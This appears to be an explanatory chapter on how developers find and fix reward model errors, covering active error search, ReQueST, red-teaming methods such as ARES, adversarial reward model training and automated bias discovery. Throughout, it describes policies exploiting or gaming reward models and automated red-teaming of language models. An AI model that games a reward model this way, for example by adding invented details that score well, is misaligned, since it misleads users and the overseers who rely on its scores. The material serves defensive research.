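The cost was between 0 and 1, and for text it depended on length. After labeling one item from every group, the method repeatedly picks the group with the highest average utility plus a bonus for groups with few labels. In a basic version, the bonus is √(2 ln N / n), where N is the total number of labels and n is the number from that group. Suppose that, after 100 labels, one group has 15 errors in 50 labels and another has 2 in 10. Ignoring costs, their scores are 0.30 + 0.43 = 0.73 and 0.20 + 0.96 = 1.16, so the next label goes to the second group. Lakkaraju and colleagues adjusted this rule because each error found leaves fewer to find in that group.

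One test used a classifier trained on black dogs and on cats of other colours, so it confidently mistook white dogs for cats. The search used many labels on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and fewer on white cats, which the classifier had learned to recognise. With enough labels for 20% of the confident predictions, the search did better than choosing at random or picking the least confident of these predictions.

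This works only if errors cluster and the features can separate them from correct predictions. In the four datasets, the errors were 32% to 37% more concentrated (measured by entropy) than in random groups of the same sizes. If the reward model's own embeddings don't separate covert tracking from ordinary phone questions, embeddings from a different model might.

### Asking about hypothetical behaviour

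A search within a pool can find errors only on cases that somebody has already collected. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, generated new cases instead. Their method, ReQueST, uses a model of the environment to invent behaviour, which a user labels as good, unsafe or neutral. Each round includes one example of each of the following:

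- behaviour on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which the ensemble may overrate
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of unsafe states
- behaviour that differs most from anything labelled so far

In one task, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. The initial data showed it moving up and to the right towards the goal, so the reward model predicted that going further in that direction would also be good. This confident error showed up in the examples with the highest predicted reward, and the user corrected it by labelling them.

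During training, the agent started far from a trap and rarely went near it, so reward models trained only on what happened in that environment detected none of the unsafe states. When an agent using these models later started close to the trap, it failed 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to detect every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

The most useful kind of example depended on the task. Leaving out the uncertain examples hurt performance most in the navigation task, while leaving out the low-reward ones hurt most in a car-racing game, because the car rarely left the road unless the method looked for such cases. When test and training conditions matched, ReQueST did no better than simpler methods on the navigation task or on recognising handwritten digits. All the users were simulated, so the results don't show how well people can judge invented behaviour.

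### Relabelling the answers that score highest

With language models, a developer can look for overrated answers by sampling many answers to a prompt and asking annotators to compare the highest-scoring one with an ordinary one. In the earlier example, 0.1% of the starting model's answers have a feature that the reward model overrates by 2 points. The table shows how many labels are needed for a 95% chance of including such an answer.

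| Answers sent to annotators | Share with the overrated feature | Labels needed | Cost at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, at random | 0.1% | 3,000 | $15,000 |
| Starting model, highest-scoring of 100 | 9.5% | 30 | $150 |
| Policy trained with β = 0.5 | 5% | about 60 | about $300 |
| Policy trained with β = 0.25 | 75% | 3 | $15 |

Training makes the error more harmful and, for the same reason, easier to find. A developer can find it before training, at little extra cost, by sampling 100 answers per prompt.

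People still have to do the labelling, because good answers get high scores too. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that when a policy is trained to exploit the reward model, treating all its high-scoring answers as bad would introduce noise. Training a policy this way finds rare answers, but it doesn't find rare prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 is about covert tracking, the developer still needs a way to get that prompt to an annotator.

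### Red-teaming

Red-teaming supplies such prompts. People or AI models deliberately write requests that might lead to harmful answers. In *ARES* (2026), Liang, Ma and colleagues have an AI model build each request from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. The same model also writes a harmful answer and a safe one, so the developer can check which one the reward model scores higher.

*ARES* first chooses components at random, then favors those that expose failures. A separate AI judge rates the harm in the policy's answer from 0 to 5. If the rating is 5 and the reward is 20, the weights of the components involved rise by 30% before rescaling. The weight of each component's category also rises, so the search covers related topics too. A cap stops any one component from dominating.

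The method records whether the reward model failed, the policy failed, or both did. It repairs the reward model first, because otherwise it would keep rewarding harmful answers while the policy trains. The repair data also includes ordinary helpfulness comparisons and harmless requests that models often refuse, to stop the reward model from always favouring refusals. Liang and colleagues report that the method made the policy substantially safer on several benchmarks and preserved its other abilities.

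An automated search can keep finding the same kind of failure. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) note in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods usually produced either varied attacks or successful ones. They got more of both by rewarding the attacking model for attacks unlike its previous ones.

Red-teaming can also help with flaws that annotators overlook. If a programmer deliberately adds a security hole to a working program, the reward model's developer knows which version is worse even if most annotators would miss the hole.

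### Automated searches for a reward model's own errors

Several methods published since 2025 search for flawed answers to ordinary prompts. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write answers that the target reward model scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. Four people compared samples of these answers with ordinary ones. They confirmed the target's error in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases for three leading reward models, compared with 13% to 24% for two other ways of finding errors. One reward model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, one to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and one to answers without punctuation.

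The experiment also helps explain why uncertainty signals error better in some cases than in others. The correlation between the two reward models' disagreement and answer quality was close to zero (−0.05) on ordinary answers but −0.70 on the adversarial ones. Disagreement may therefore be a good sign of error only when it is extreme, and the search has to create such cases.

Adding the adversarial pairs to the training data let the policy improve for two to three times as many steps before it began exploiting the reward model. The process needed no new human labels, because Bukharin and colleagues assumed that the ordinary answer in each pair was better. It took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. At $3 an hour, the extra computing costs about $1,300, the price of about 270 labels at $5 each. The search misses errors that both reward models share.

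*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* starts with the 5% of training pairs that the reward model predicts most confidently, which uncertainty-guided selection would never choose. To find underrated answers, the method has a well-behaved policy propose likely next words and picks the ones that lower the reward. To find overrated answers, it uses a policy trained on flipped preferences and picks the words that raise the reward. Adding the wrongly ranked answers, with the correct ranking, increased the training set for Anthropic's data by 10%, from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69%, a difference of three pairs out of 512.

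In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) look for general descriptions of errors instead of individual examples. An AI model reads answers and their scores, then suggests features that the reward model might favour. Other models rewrite answers to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. If a feature raises the reward but an AI judge prefers the version without it, the method keeps the feature and tries variations of it.

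They applied this to a leading reward model from Skywork and found 17 candidate biases across 7 of 20 topics. A final test confirmed 10 of them. In some conversations, the reward model gave higher rewards to answers with three spaces between words. When users asked about events that never happened, adding invented details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a 93% preference for the version with invented details, but the judge chose it only 16% of the time.

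Features that appeared in very few of the sampled answers were easy to miss. The main expense was the AI judge, so this kind of search should get cheaper quickly. However, it can't find a bias that the judge shares. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six possible biases from only 50 pairs of answers, including one towards impressive-sounding language. Fine-tuning three reward models on examples of these biases improved their scores on two tests of bias.

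### Splitting a budget

Suppose a developer has $250,000 and uses the figures from the break-even example, where a random label costs $5, an uncertainty-guided label costs $6 and the label efficiency factor is 1.5. Suppose also that an adversarial comparison costs $15, because somebody has to write the prompt or the answer. One possible split is:

| Purpose | Share | Labels | What the money buys |
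|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-guided | 70% | 29,167 | As much average accuracy as 43,750 random labels |
| Random, in equal numbers from 25 categories | 15% | 7,500 | A 95% chance of seeing any failure that affects 1% of a category |
| Adversarial | 15% | 2,500 | About 625 errors, if one attempt in four succeeds |

The developer can use the random labels twice, first to test the reward model and then to train it. If we treat them as ordinary random labels and assume that the adversarial ones add nothing to average accuracy, the whole budget improves accuracy as much as 51,250 random labels would. Spending it all on uncertainty-guided labels would be equivalent to 62,500. Under the power law used earlier, the split leaves the avoidable error 4% higher. If that error is 10 percentage points, accuracy falls by 0.4 points. Because of diminishing returns, diverting some of a large budget to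 looking for hidden errors reduces average accuracy only slightly.

No published experiment seems to have compared different splits of a human labelling budget among these three purposes, so the 70%, 15% and 15% are only an illustration. ReQueST gave each of its four kinds of example an equal share, but Reddy and colleagues didn't test other proportions. Bukharin and colleagues found that about 1,000 adversarial pairs worked best and that adding more made the policy worse, probably because the pairs were too similar. This is a reason to avoid a very large adversarial share unless the search keeps finding new kinds of error.

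The developer can adjust the split as results arrive. If red-teaming stops finding new errors, the developer can spend that money elsewhere. The share for random checks should stay, because without it the developer can't tell whether the reward model has improved or the search has stopped working.

### Counting harm as well as accuracy

The break-even rule values a label by how much it improves average results, so it assigns almost no value to fixing a rare error. Suppose a policy writes 100 million answers a month and its reward model has two faults. One makes 1% of answers slightly less funny, at a cost to users of 1 cent per answer. The other makes one answer in 10,000 dangerous, with an average harm of $100. The first fault costs $10,000 a month and the second costs $1 million. An accuracy score would still give the first fault 100 times as much weight, because it affects 100 times as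 many answers.

If 30,000 random labels costing $150,000 in total led to a fix for the dangerous answers, the harm avoided would exceed that cost in under five days. Red-teaming might find the same error for a few hundred dollars. The harm figures are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain, but the dangerous answers would still rank first even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten.

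The formula that Lakkaraju and colleagues used gives every error a value of 1, but a developer could replace that number with an estimate of the error's harm. The researchers also suggest lowering the value of further errors of one kind once the search has found enough of them, so that the remaining labels go towards errors nobody has seen yet.
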